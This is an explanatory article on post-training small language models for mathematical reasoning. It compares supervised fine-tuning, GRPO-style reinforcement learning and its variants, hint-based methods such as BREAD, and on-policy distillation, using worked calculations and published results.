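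Training on short or repeated examples can raise the score after SFT without making GRPO more effective. Short solutions are closer to what the model already writes, so it learns them quickly. Many passes over the same examples make its answers more accurate but also more alike. GRPO learns from differences between rollouts for the same problem. If a model solves some problems almost every time and never solves the rest, GRPO has very few differences to learn from, even if the model's pass@1 is high.

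In one comparison, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on varied examples without repetition scored 5 points lower on MATH-500 after SFT than one trained on fewer, repeated examples, but about 6 points higher after GRPO. Some repetition is still useful. In most of the experiments, two passes over half the examples beat one pass over all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning. Eight passes gave a better SFT score than two but a worse final result.

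Kang and colleagues looked for a better way to choose among models after SFT. One candidate was the loss on traces they had held out of training, which rises when a model starts to memorize its examples. Another was pass@64. They measured how well each one ranked the models by their scores after GRPO. A rank correlation of 1 means that the order was exactly right, and 0 means that there was no relationship:

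| What varied in SFT | Predictor | Llama 3 8B | Mistral NeMo 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Pass@1 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| | Held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| | Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Pass@1 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| | Pass@64 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Pass@1 is a fair guide, but pass@64 is clearly better, which supports the Weibo group's decision to choose checkpoints by pass@k. Measuring pass@64 takes at least 64 answers per problem, but this takes little compute compared with a GRPO run, which took up to five days on eight GPUs. Held-out loss doesn't work for comparing datasets, because some kinds of text are easier to predict.

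The table covers only models of 8 and 12 billion parameters. The group used Qwen3-4B for examples rather than to test the predictors, because many of its versions performed so similarly after GRPO. They also limited every trace and answer to 8,000 tokens, which puts long reasoning at a disadvantage. It is therefore still unclear how well pass@64 would rank 1- to 4-billion-parameter models that write 20,000 tokens at a time.

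A cleaner but much more artificial experiment supports the same conclusion. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes three models that learned a form of modular arithmetic, one from examples that worked forward, one from examples that worked backward and one from examples that worked both ways. After SFT, all three did about equally well on problems with two to five steps. After reinforcement learning, only the model that had learned both ways was nearly perfect on problems with six to nine steps.

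For the same reason, Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning's scores after SFT and DPO don't show which checkpoint was the better starting point for reinforcement learning. DPO raised the model's AIME score from 43.3% to 50.0%, but the SFT checkpoint might have gained more from reinforcement learning than the 7.5 points the DPO checkpoint did. The Microsoft group would have had to run reinforcement learning from both checkpoints to find out.

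## When does reinforcement learning help a small model?

Reinforcement learning raised Llama 3.2 1B's GSM8K score by 35 points in Siri's recipe, but ordinary GRPO after SFT left Qwen2.5-0.5B slightly worse than SFT alone. Results vary partly because models start from different levels. With GRPO, a model can learn from a problem only if some of its answers are right and others are wrong, and a weak model gets every answer wrong on many training problems.

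### How GRPO turns rewards into an update

For each problem, GRPO samples a group of G rollouts from the current model and gives rollout i a reward Rᵢ. It then calculates the rollout's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

Here std is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. Suppose the model tries the problem about Roger's tennis balls eight times and gets the correct answer, 11, twice. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Rewards of +1 and −1, which the Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning recipe uses, give the same advantages, because they double both each reward's difference from the mean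 and the standard deviation.

Rare results get advantages of larger magnitude. If one of the eight rollouts is correct, its advantage is +2.65. If seven are correct, each correct rollout has an advantage of +0.38, and the wrong one has −2.65.

The training step then adjusts the model's parameters to increase the average, over all rollouts, of

min( rᵢAᵢ, clip(rᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ )

The ratio rᵢ is the probability of the rollout under the model being updated, divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Many versions compute the ratio separately for each token. At the start of an update the two models are identical, so the ratio is 1. The first step is therefore the same as an SFT step on the model's own answers, with each answer weighted by its advantage. A negative weight makes the tokens of a wrong answer less probable.

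Clipping keeps the update small. With ε = 0.2, making a token in a correct rollout more probable stops improving the objective once its probability reaches 1.2 times its old value. That limit is 60% for a token that started at 50%, but only 1.2% for one that started at 1%. Some recipes raise the upper limit to 1.28 so that rare but useful tokens can become common sooner. Many also subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from a frozen copy of itself.

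### When every rollout fails

If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model gets no help with a problem it can't yet solve. Every advantage is also zero when all eight are correct, but that matters less because the model has little left to learn from the problem.

How often this happens depends on the chance that one rollout is correct. The chance that a group contains at least one success is simply the problem's pass@k, with k equal to the size of the group:

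| Chance of solving the problem in one try | Group of 8 has a success | Group of 128 has a success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 12% |
| 1% | 8% | 72% |
| 10% | 57% | nearly 100% |

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time gets something to learn from in about one of every 13 groups of eight attempts. A stronger model that solves it 10% of the time gets something to learn from in more than half its groups. Larger groups help the weaker model, but a group of 128 takes 16 times as much computation as a group of eight. When traces run to 16,000 tokens, a group of 128 can require 2 million tokens.

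These failures are common in practice. In *BREAD*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model with ordinary GRPO. The model failed all eight attempts on nearly half the problems in a batch of 256, and its validation accuracy stopped improving.

### What went wrong with Phi-4-Mini

Xu and colleagues at Microsoft ran into three difficulties when they first tried GRPO on Phi-4-Mini after mid-training. One was that training was unstable because the model's answers varied too much in length. Correct answers to the same problem ranged from about 12,000 to 20,000 tokens.

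Another problem was uniform groups, in which the rollouts are all right or all wrong. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards these groups and samples extra problems to replace them, but training on the groups it kept was still unstable because their rollouts also varied in length. On hard problems, Phi-4-Mini needed a group of 128 rollouts to produce even one correct answer. In such a group, the correct answer would have an advantage of +11.3 and each of the 127 wrong ones −0.09, so the update would depend heavily on a single rollout.

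The last was a mismatch in temperature, which controls how randomly the model samples. The group trained at a temperature of 1.0, to encourage varied answers, but tested at 0.6. If a model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1.0, lowering it to 0.6 changes them to about 91% and 9%. The model therefore sampled unlikely tokens more often in training than in the test, and the group saw a substantial gap in performance between the two temperatures.

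Their remedies were:

- To reduce the differences in length, they sampled answers in advance and kept only problems whose answers were fairly uniform in length.
- For hard problems, they drew a large group, kept all the correct answers and randomly picked an equal number of wrong ones. One correct and one wrong answer then have advantages of +1 and −1. They also dropped problems that the model solved more than about half the time.
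- They lowered the temperature steadily from 1.0 to 0.6 over the first half of training and kept it there.

The group then compared this recipe with DAPO by measuring the share of AIME 2024 problems on which the most common of 16 answers was correct. This share fell steadily during DAPO training but rose with the new recipe.

The three changes together made reinforcement learning work for this model, but they weren't tested one by one, so any of them could account for most of the improvement. The comparison also doesn't show that DAPO is generally bad. In tests by Yue and colleagues on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, DAPO had a slightly higher pass@1 than GRPO on held-out competition problems (26.5% versus 25.1%), although it needed three to six times as many samples per batch as the other algorithms. Phi-4-Mini's very long answers may have been the real difficulty. The remedy, selecting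 problems whose answers are similar in length, may exclude those that a model can solve either quickly or by a long search.

### Favoring problems solved half the time

Xu and colleagues at Weibo took a different approach with VibeThinker-1.5B. Their algorithm, MGPO, multiplies every advantage in a group by a weight that is highest when half the rollouts are correct. If p is now the share of correct rollouts, the weight is

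w = exp(−λD), where D = p log(p/0.5) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/0.5)

D measures how far the group is from an even split. It is 0 when p = 0.5 and grows as p approaches 0 or 1. λ controls how strongly the weighting favors even splits, and λ = 0 gives ordinary GRPO. The rationale for this weighting is that the model is most uncertain about problems it solves half the time, so it has the most to learn from them.

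GRPO already has this preference to some extent. The table below adds up the positive advantages in a group of eight, first for GRPO and then for MGPO with λ = 1:

| Correct rollouts | GRPO | Weight | MGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 of 8 | 3.46 | 0.88 | 3.04 |
| 1 of 8 | 2.65 | 0.73 | 1.93 |

MGPO strengthens the preference for problems the model solves about half the time. It can't help when every attempt at a problem fails, because the advantages it multiplies are all zero. It also reduces the credit for a lone success on a hard problem, and gives a problem solved once in eight attempts the same weight as one solved seven times. Microsoft's recipe instead drops the easier problems.

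Both VibeThinker models score very well, but neither report compares MGPO with ordinary GRPO on the same starting model. The SFT stages alone could explain much of the models' performance, so there is no good evidence yet that MGPO's weighting matters.

Before each stage of VibeThinker-3B's training, the group also removed problems that the model always or never solved. They used one program to generate rollouts as fast as possible and another to train the model. The two programs can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, so the ratio r isn't exactly 1 even before the model has changed. As the group made the first program faster, this mismatch grew large enough to destabilize training and sometimes ruin it. To limit the damage, they trained only on rollouts from the current version of the model.

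### Should answers start short?

A common way to save computation is to limit the length of rollouts at first and raise the limit later. The Weibo group trained VibeThinker-1.5B on mathematics with a context window of 16,000 tokens, then 32,000. The context window is the most text, question and answer together, that the model can handle at once. The group found that raising it in stages gave better results with less computation.

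The same approach made VibeThinker-3B worse. The model began to write incomplete or overly short reasoning, and widening the window later didn't fully repair the damage. Its training therefore used a single window of 64,000 tokens from the start.

A narrow window can do this because the reward counts a cut-off answer as wrong. If a sound solution needs 20,000 tokens and the program stops it at 16,000, it has no final answer, and GRPO makes every token in it less probable, including the correct steps. This helps a model whose longest answers are mostly aimless repetition, but it harms one whose longest answers are its best attempts at the hardest problems.

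Xu and colleagues suspect that this explains why their two models differed. They had filtered the 3-billion-parameter model's SFT data more strictly, so its long answers contained less filler for the window to cut. That is plausible, but the two models also had different base models and training data, and the group gives no scores for the failed runs. This makes the result weak evidence that 3-billion-parameter models in general need a wide window. Before training, it is useful to check how many of a model's correct answers a given limit would cut off. OctoThinker's Llama model, which tended to repeat itself, did well with a limit that rose in stages.

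### Does reinforcement learning add new ability?

Yue and colleagues argue that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce and doesn't give it new ones. Besides the finding that base models overtake RLVR-trained ones at large k, they compare which problems each model solved. With up to 1,024 answers per problem, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. The version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. On a sample of 51 LiveCodeBench problems, the trained version of another Qwen model solved 20, only one of which the original had missed.

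They also measured how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model. On two AIME problems, these answers were about as probable as the ones the base model was most likely to write. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k they tested. They conclude that distillation can bring in new ways of reasoning and that current RLVR can't.

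Their scores for GRPO on 821 held-out problems show when the loss occurs:

| GRPO steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

In the first 150 training steps, pass@1 rose 14.9 points and pass@256 fell only 0.8. In the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose 3.2 points and pass@256 fell 4.4. The early loss is small enough that the choice of algorithm matters. Reinforce++, one of the six algorithms compared, finished slightly above the base model on pass@256, at 69.7%. So the case that reinforcement learning adds no new ability is strong for long runs on a fixed set of problems and much weaker for short ones.

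None of these models is small, but Yue and colleagues cite Dang, Baek and colleagues, who saw pass@k fall quickly when they trained the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on GSM8K.

NVIDIA's ProRL project drew the opposite conclusion from training DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) state it in their title, *Prolonged Reinforcement Learning Expands Reasoning Boundaries in Large Language Models*. According to *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025), the training had eight stages over about 2,450 steps, with 16 to 32 rollouts per problem. A penalty discouraged the model from moving away from a frozen copy of itself. When the model had moved too far, the NVIDIA group replaced the copy with the current model so that the penalty didn't hold back further learning.

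The Weibo group's comparison table lists AIME 2024 scores of 28.5% for the starting model and 48.1% for ProRL. Both sides of the dispute expect pass@1 to rise, so this large gain can't settle it. The same table shows the GPQA Diamond score rising from 15.9% to 41.8%. Part of that gain is probably better answer formatting, since 15.9% is worse than guessing and DeepSeek's own tests gave the starting model 33.8%.

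ProRL's starting model may also matter more than the length of training. Yue and colleagues mostly trained base models for mathematics, while ProRL started from a model that had already learned from hundreds of thousands of R1's traces. Yue and colleagues found that distillation widens the range of solutions a model can produce, which would give reinforcement learning more solutions to reinforce.

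Phi-4-Mini had also been distilled, and its pass@k didn't fall after reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues plotted pass@k on AIME 2024 before and after that stage, and the later model scored about 7 points higher on average. The test has only 30 problems, so 7 points is about two problems. This is stronger evidence that reinforcement learning needn't lower a small model's pass@k than that it adds new ability.

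### Training on problems that are already solved

Chen and colleagues give the most useful reply to Yue and colleagues, accepting that pass@k falls and explaining why. They measured the drop in pass@256 over 20 passes with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and they point out that most RLVR updates can't raise pass@256. If one rollout in eight is correct, the model's chance of solving the problem on each try is probably around 1/8. The chance of failing all 256 tries would then be only (7/8)²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻¹⁵. Even if the true chance per try were 1%, the model would succeed within 256 tries 92% of the time.

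Further training on a problem the model has nearly mastered can raise pass@1 but adds almost nothing to pass@256. The model's answers also become more alike, which can make it lose solutions to other problems. In one training run, the share of training problems with at least seven correct rollouts out of eight rose from 16% to 64%, so the model spent more and more of its training on problems it had nearly mastered.

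To test this, the group trained only on problems for which all eight rollouts had failed. Pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's. Training on problems with higher success rates lowered it, and the higher the success rate, the more it fell.

Ordinary GRPO wouldn't work in that experiment because its advantages would all be zero. Chen and colleagues apparently use rewards of +1 and −1 directly, without subtracting the group's mean, so a wrong answer still counts as −1 when every answer in the group is wrong. Making those wrong answers less probable makes all other answers slightly more probable, including correct ones.

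The same paper also reports that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary RLVR, though more problems changed from solvable to unsolvable. Some of these changes are likely to be luck, because a model that solves a problem 0.2% of the time has a 60% chance of failing it 256 times in a row. The experiment with failed problems is better evidence because it changed the training and measured the average effect.

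*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that RLVR can both shrink and expand what a model can solve. It proposes a similar remedy, which is to train only on rollouts that did worse than their group's average. In the tennis-ball example, this variant of GRPO would keep the six updates of −0.58 and drop the two of +1.73. Models trained this way improved about as much as with ordinary GRPO and kept most of the base model's variety, but they still learn nothing from a group in which every answer fails.

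The dispute is now more about which problems a model trains on. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues in its title for a planned order of problems. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the field, reinforcement learning mainly improves a model on problems it already solves but may produce new behavior at the edge of its ability. That is consistent with the 100-million-parameter models that learned 20-step problems in a setting where they had seen only two-step ones.

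### Are the refinements necessary?

By late 2025, nearly every recipe for reinforcement learning on 1.5-billion-parameter models combined several refinements, such as staged windows, length penalties and filtering of problems. JustRL keeps only one refinement, a higher upper clipping limit of 1.28. It is otherwise plain GRPO with eight rollouts per problem, a 16,000-token window, a temperature of 1.0 and a fixed learning rate.

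They trained DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model this way for 4,380 steps, which took 32 GPUs about 15 days. Its average over nine mathematics tests rose from 37.7% to 54.9%, slightly above the 53.1% of ProRL-V2, a longer version of NVIDIA's run. The same settings raised OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B, a stronger starting model, from 56.7% to 64.3%. (The curve for AIME 2024 during the first run reaches 58%, but the final results table gives 52.6%.)

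JustRL reports using half as much computation as ProRL-V2, about 140 billion tokens compared with 280 billion. The larger figure includes a factor of two because JustRL estimates that ProRL discards half of its rollouts by filtering out groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. Without that factor, the budgets are equal. Both figures also assume that every rollout fills its context window, but JustRL's answers shrank to between 4,000 and 5,000 tokens early in training. It is safer to conclude that JustRL's simple recipe did about as well as ProRL-V2's complicated one with roughly equal computation.

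Filtering might not save much compute. If half of all groups are uniform, plain GRPO wastes half its rollouts, and a filtered recipe has to sample twice as many problems to fill a batch, so both need the same number of rollouts per useful group.

Adding a penalty on very long answers made AIME 2024 accuracy level off at 50% instead of 55%. Adding a more lenient answer checker as well lowered this to 45%. In both runs the model's token choices became much less varied, which suggests that it stopped exploring too early. The group didn't test the checker without the penalty, so the checker's separate effect is unknown.

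JustRL's models did not need the special treatment that Phi-4-Mini did, probably in part because their training problems were easier for them. In the DeepSeek run, the average reward rose from about −0.6 to +0.4. If the rewards are +1 and −1, accuracy rose from about 20% to 70%. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time has an 83% chance of at least one success in a group of eight attempts. The JustRL models' answers were also much shorter than Phi-4-Mini's.

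JustRL shows that refinements to reinforcement learning aren't always necessary, but it tested this only on mathematics, with two models that had already learned to reason from a teacher's traces. JustRL acknowledges these limits, and it didn't test most of the refinements it left out.

### Starting from part of a solution

For a weaker model, one way out of a group of failures is to send the problem back to SFT. Zhang and colleagues instead keep the problem in reinforcement learning and give the model the beginning of an expert's solution. Their method, BREAD, works like this:

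1. Sample eight rollouts as usual. If any is correct, update the model with GRPO.
2. If all eight fail, divide the expert solution into ten parts, add the first half to the question and sample eight more rollouts.
3. If all of these fail, give a longer piece of the solution. If all succeed, give a shorter one.
4. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, use it for the update.

A hint helps because it leaves the model fewer steps to get right, and the chances of getting each step right multiply. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. It completes the solution 0.6% of the time, so a group of eight attempts has about a 5% chance of containing a success. With the first five steps given, the model succeeds 7.8% of the time, and the group's chance rises to 48%. With eight steps given, the group's chance is 97%. As the model improves, it needs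 shorter hints, until it can solve the problem without any.

The group fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on MATH and on NuminaMath-CoT, a harder set of competition problems:

| Model and dataset | GRPO | SFT, then GRPO | BREAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, MATH | 59.0 | 77.4 | 78.8 |
| 3 billion, MATH | 68.1 | 84.6 | 84.3 |
| 1.5 billion, NuminaMath-CoT | 34.7 | 24.2 | 36.1 |
| 3 billion, NuminaMath-CoT | 47.5 | 53.7 | 64.7 |

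BREAD clearly beats plain GRPO on MATH, but it only matches SFT on the expert solutions followed by GRPO. It beats both alternatives by a large margin only with the 3-billion-parameter model on the harder problems. On those problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gained only 1.4 points over GRPO. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a student model may fail even when given most of the solution, if it can't follow the expert's reasoning.

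They also tested the 3-billion-parameter model on 500 problems that it had failed three times in a row after SFT, using 400 for training and 100 for testing. The model improved little or not at all with GRPO, SFT, or SFT followed by GRPO, but it improved steadily with BREAD. They call such problems unsolvable by ordinary training, which is too strong, because a model that solves a problem 20% of the time still fails three times in a row about half the time. But every method used the same 400 training problems, so the difference in results is evidence that hints help where rewards are rare.

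BREAD matched the best accuracy of SFT followed by GRPO in a quarter of the training steps, and the researchers estimate that this saved about 75% of the computation. The estimate uses the average length of the expert solutions instead of the actual rollout length. Searching for the right hint also takes extra rollouts, up to about four more groups for a problem divided into ten parts. The estimate also leaves out the work of obtaining the expert solutions, although BREAD needed them for only 37% of the NuminaMath-CoT problems and 19% of the MATH problems.

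Hints seem less useful for a stronger model. QuestA, another recipe that adds partial solutions to the questions, raised OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B to 63.8% on the nine tests, while JustRL raised the same model to 64.3% without hints. The starting model already solved 59% of AIME 2024, so it probably had fewer groups in which every attempt failed.

### Reinforcement learning or SFT on the same problems?

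A developer with a set of problems and worked solutions could also use them for SFT and stop there. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained one copy of Qwen3-4B's base model with SFT and another with reinforcement learning on the same dataset:

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | SciQ | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26.0 | 13.3 | 78.5 | 20.1 |
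| After SFT | 68.4 | 13.3 | 51.8 | 19.6 |
| After reinforcement learning | 77.0 | 26.7 | 89.5 | 50.5 |

Reinforcement learning did better than SFT on mathematics and on SciQ, a set of science questions on which SFT made the model much worse. The researchers compared the models' internal activations and found that SFT quickly created many specialized features, while reinforcement learning changed the base model less. This could explain why the model trained with reinforcement learning forgot less.

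The AIME difference is only four problems. The base model's CommonsenseQA score is what guessing among five options would give, so reinforcement learning may only have taught the model to answer in the right format. Qwen3-4B is also a favorable case, because it learned much of its mathematics in pretraining and could already solve some of the problems. Reinforcement learning takes more computation than SFT on the same data, because it has to generate a group of new answers for every problem before each update, while SFT trains on existing solutions.

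## What changes when the teacher scores the student's own attempts?

SFT gives a small model feedback on every token, but only on text that another model or a person wrote. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own rollouts, but gives only one reward per rollout. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the rollout, as in reinforcement learning, and the teacher scores every token in it.

### What copying doesn't teach

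A student trained on fixed traces only practises continuing the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own. Suppose it wrongly writes that Roger's two cans hold 5 tennis balls. The teacher's traces never contained that line, so the student has had no practice at fixing it. Its next step is then more likely to be wrong too, and each mistake takes it further from the text it trained on. *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines, compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, who plays excellent moves in positions a beginner rarely reaches.

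Long traces do contain corrections, but they correct the teacher's mistakes, which may be quite unlike the student's. Researchers disagree about how much this mismatch matters. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) cites one study that found it may not be critical and several that blame it for poor text. Reverse speculative decoding makes the traces more familiar to the student, but the student still trains on a fixed set of them.

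### Scoring a rollout token by token

The version that Thinking Machines used works like this:

1. Sample a rollout from the student.
2. Give the teacher the same problem and the student's rollout, and record the probability it assigns to each token the student wrote.
3. Give each token the reward log p_T − log p_S, where p_T is the teacher's probability for it and p_S is the student's.
4. Make tokens with positive rewards more probable and tokens with negative rewards less probable, using the same kind of update as in reinforcement learning. Then sample new rollouts from the updated student.

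Suppose the student writes "Two cans hold 5 balls, and 5 + 5 = 10." The student gave the first "5" a probability of 20%, but the teacher gives it 0.2%, so that token's reward is log(0.002/0.2) = −4.6. The student gave "10" a probability of 90%, and the teacher gives it 99% because 5 + 5 equals 10, so its reward is +0.10. GRPO would give both tokens the same negative advantage because the final answer is wrong.

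The scores can therefore locate a mistake, but they don't measure whether the answer is right. Thinking Machines shows this with a question about ice cubes in a frying pan, which a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model treated as plain arithmetic, ignoring that the ice would melt. A 235-billion-parameter teacher penalized the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the text before it.

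### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two are identical, and otherwise its value depends on which distribution comes first. Summing over all possible next tokens v,

forward KL = Σ p_T(v) log [p_T(v) / p_S(v)]

reverse KL = Σ p_S(v) log [p_S(v) / p_T(v)]

SFT on text sampled from the teacher minimizes forward KL, which is large when the student gives little probability to a token that is likely under the teacher. Reverse KL is large when the student gives high probability to a token that is unlikely under the teacher. The token reward in step 3, averaged over the tokens the student might sample, equals the negative of the reverse KL.

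A student that could copy the teacher perfectly would bring both to zero, so the choice matters most when it can't. Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The first two begin valid solutions and the third begins a mistake. If the student can manage only one of two approximations, the measures disagree about which is better:

| Student's probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
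|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

The first student has the lower forward KL. It keeps both solutions but makes the mistake a third of the time. The second has the lower reverse KL, and makes the mistake only 2% of the time but almost never uses one of the solutions. On a problem where only that solution works, the first student has a 96% chance of trying it at least once in eight attempts, compared with 15% for the second. Training with reverse KL can therefore raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k.

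The direction of the divergence and the source of the text are separate choices. A student can generate its own rollouts and still train with forward KL, provided the teacher's probabilities are available for tokens the student didn't sample.

### From T5 to Qwen3

Agarwal and colleagues varied how much of the training text the student wrote and which divergence it was trained to minimize. They used T5 students of 77, 250 and 800 million parameters and a teacher of about 3 billion. For GSM8K, they started from models fine-tuned on the PaLM traces that Magister and colleagues had collected. With a calculator, the teacher solved 27.9% of the problems and the 250-million-parameter student 10.2%. Once the student wrote at least 25% of the training text, increasing its share usually improved its performance. On average across the three sizes, on-policy distillation improved arithmetic reasoning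 1.9 times as much as standard distillation methods did. Forward KL worked well on GSM8K, but reverse KL was much better for general instruction following.

The same year, Gu, Dong and colleagues introduced MiniLLM, which uses reinforcement learning to minimize reverse KL over whole answers. Agarwal and colleagues consider their method simpler and more stable, because MiniLLM needs extra measures against noisy updates and a bias in answer length.

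Alibaba then used on-policy distillation for its smaller Qwen3 models, including those with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), each student first trained on answers from larger models, both with and without long reasoning. It then wrote its own answers, and training brought its token probabilities closer to those of a 32- or 235-billion-parameter teacher. Alibaba tested the second phase against reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter model, using mathematics and code questions. Both runs started from the same checkpoint:

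| Training of Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase only | 55.0 | 42.8 | 55.6 | 42.0 | – |
| First phase, then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 61.3 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| First phase, then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 63.3 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation scored higher on all four tests with a tenth of the GPU hours. Those hours don't include training the teacher, which had already been through reinforcement learning, so anyone without a strong teacher would need to count that training too. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* also credits distillation with widening the range of problems the student can solve, because pass@64 rose from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME 2024 and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME 2025, an increase of one problem on each test.

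For the small models, the report gives only the scores of the finished versions. The last row is DeepSeek's student, which trained on fixed traces alone:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10.7 | 77.6 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 | 93.4 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.8 | 97.0 | 55.9 |
| R1 distilled, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

Qwen3-1.7B is only slightly larger than DeepSeek's model and scores 19 points higher on AIME 2024. The two models also had different base models, teachers and fine-tuning data, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from on-policy distillation.

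### The Thinking Machines study

Thinking Machines tried to reproduce the savings, again with an 8-billion-parameter student. SFT on 400,000 problems with traces from QwQ-32B brought the Qwen3-8B base model to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using 77,000 problems with four rollouts each, then raised the score to 70%.

The study estimates that reaching 70% with more SFT would have taken about 2 million problems and 9 times as much computation if the extra traces already existed, or 30 times as much if the teacher had to generate them. Nobody ran the additional SFT, so this estimate extends the trend from the first 400,000 problems. The reinforcement-learning result in the comparison comes from Alibaba.

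The teacher was also no larger than the student. Thinking Machines used the finished Qwen3-8B because it performed slightly better than the 32-billion-parameter model. They still calculated the compute as if they had used the larger model. The experiment shows that a base model can quickly learn to imitate a finished model of its own size. A much smaller student may not learn as quickly.

In a second experiment, the company trained the same base model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than 10 steps. With shorter rollouts and smaller batches, it needed 50 to 100 times less computation, an even larger reduction than in the first experiment. This worked only because reinforcement learning had already found the behavior to copy. Training on a single problem for 20 steps, with 256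 rollouts per step, was also enough to roughly match the teacher on AIME 2024.

On-policy distillation can also repair damage from SFT. Qwen3-8B's score on IFEval, the test of following formatting rules, fell from 85% to 79% after the model trained on a mix of company documents and chat. On-policy distillation with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher then raised the score to 83%, and the model kept what it had learned about the documents.

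### How much do small students gain?

Lin, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation*, trained four small students, with these averages over six mathematics tests:

| Student | Teacher | Student before | Student after | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 distilled, 1.5 billion | JustRL, 1.5 billion | 41.0 | 54.7 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B base model | 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 after reinforcement learning | 17.3 | 21.2 | 30.9 |
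| Llama 3.2 3B | A 3-billion-parameter Llama trained for mathematics | 11.3 | 18.2 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, without long reasoning | The same model after reinforcement learning | 42.0 | 64.1 | 66.0 |

The three students with a teacher of their own size closed about 90% of the gap to that teacher. Qwen3-1.7B, whose teacher was more than twice as large, closed 29%. The difference in size can't be the only reason, because a 30-billion-parameter student closed just 30% of the gap to a teacher of the same size. That teacher was a later release, and its reasoning may have been less similar to the student's.

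*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* gives two conditions for success that fit these results. The student and teacher must have compatible ways of thinking, and the teacher must have abilities that are new to the student. A copy of the student trained with reinforcement learning usually meets both conditions, but training such a teacher can be expensive.

The exact size of each token's reward seems to matter little. Lin and colleagues replaced it with +1 if the teacher gave the token a higher probability than the student did, and −1 if lower. The four averages changed by at most 1 point, and three of them rose. For the 4-billion-parameter student, they also tried rewarding only tokens to which the teacher gave at least 2.2 times the student's probability. These were under 1.5% of all tokens, yet the student averaged 64.5%. The exact size probably matters little because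 the student keeps returning to similar situations, and if an update moves a probability too far, the sign of the reward reverses the next time.

### Why the teacher's guidance fades

The method assumes that the teacher's scores stay useful throughout a rollout. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, tested this by having DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student begin AIME solutions and a 32-billion-parameter teacher finish them. The more the student had written, the less often the teacher reached the correct answer. The probability of the teacher's top next token also fell, but it stayed much higher when the teacher continued its own text. In training runs with different length limits, accuracy improved as the limit rose from 3,000 to 9,000 tokens, leveled off around 16,000 and dropped at 39,000.

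If the teacher assigns ten tokens the same probability, its part of the reward is the same for all ten and can't help the student choose among them. With p_T constant, log p_T − log p_S is lowest for the tokens the student already picks most often, so the formula implies that training would make the student's choices more random. Liu, Lou and colleagues argue instead that what remains of the reward reinforces the student's existing habits, but neither effect would correct a mistake.

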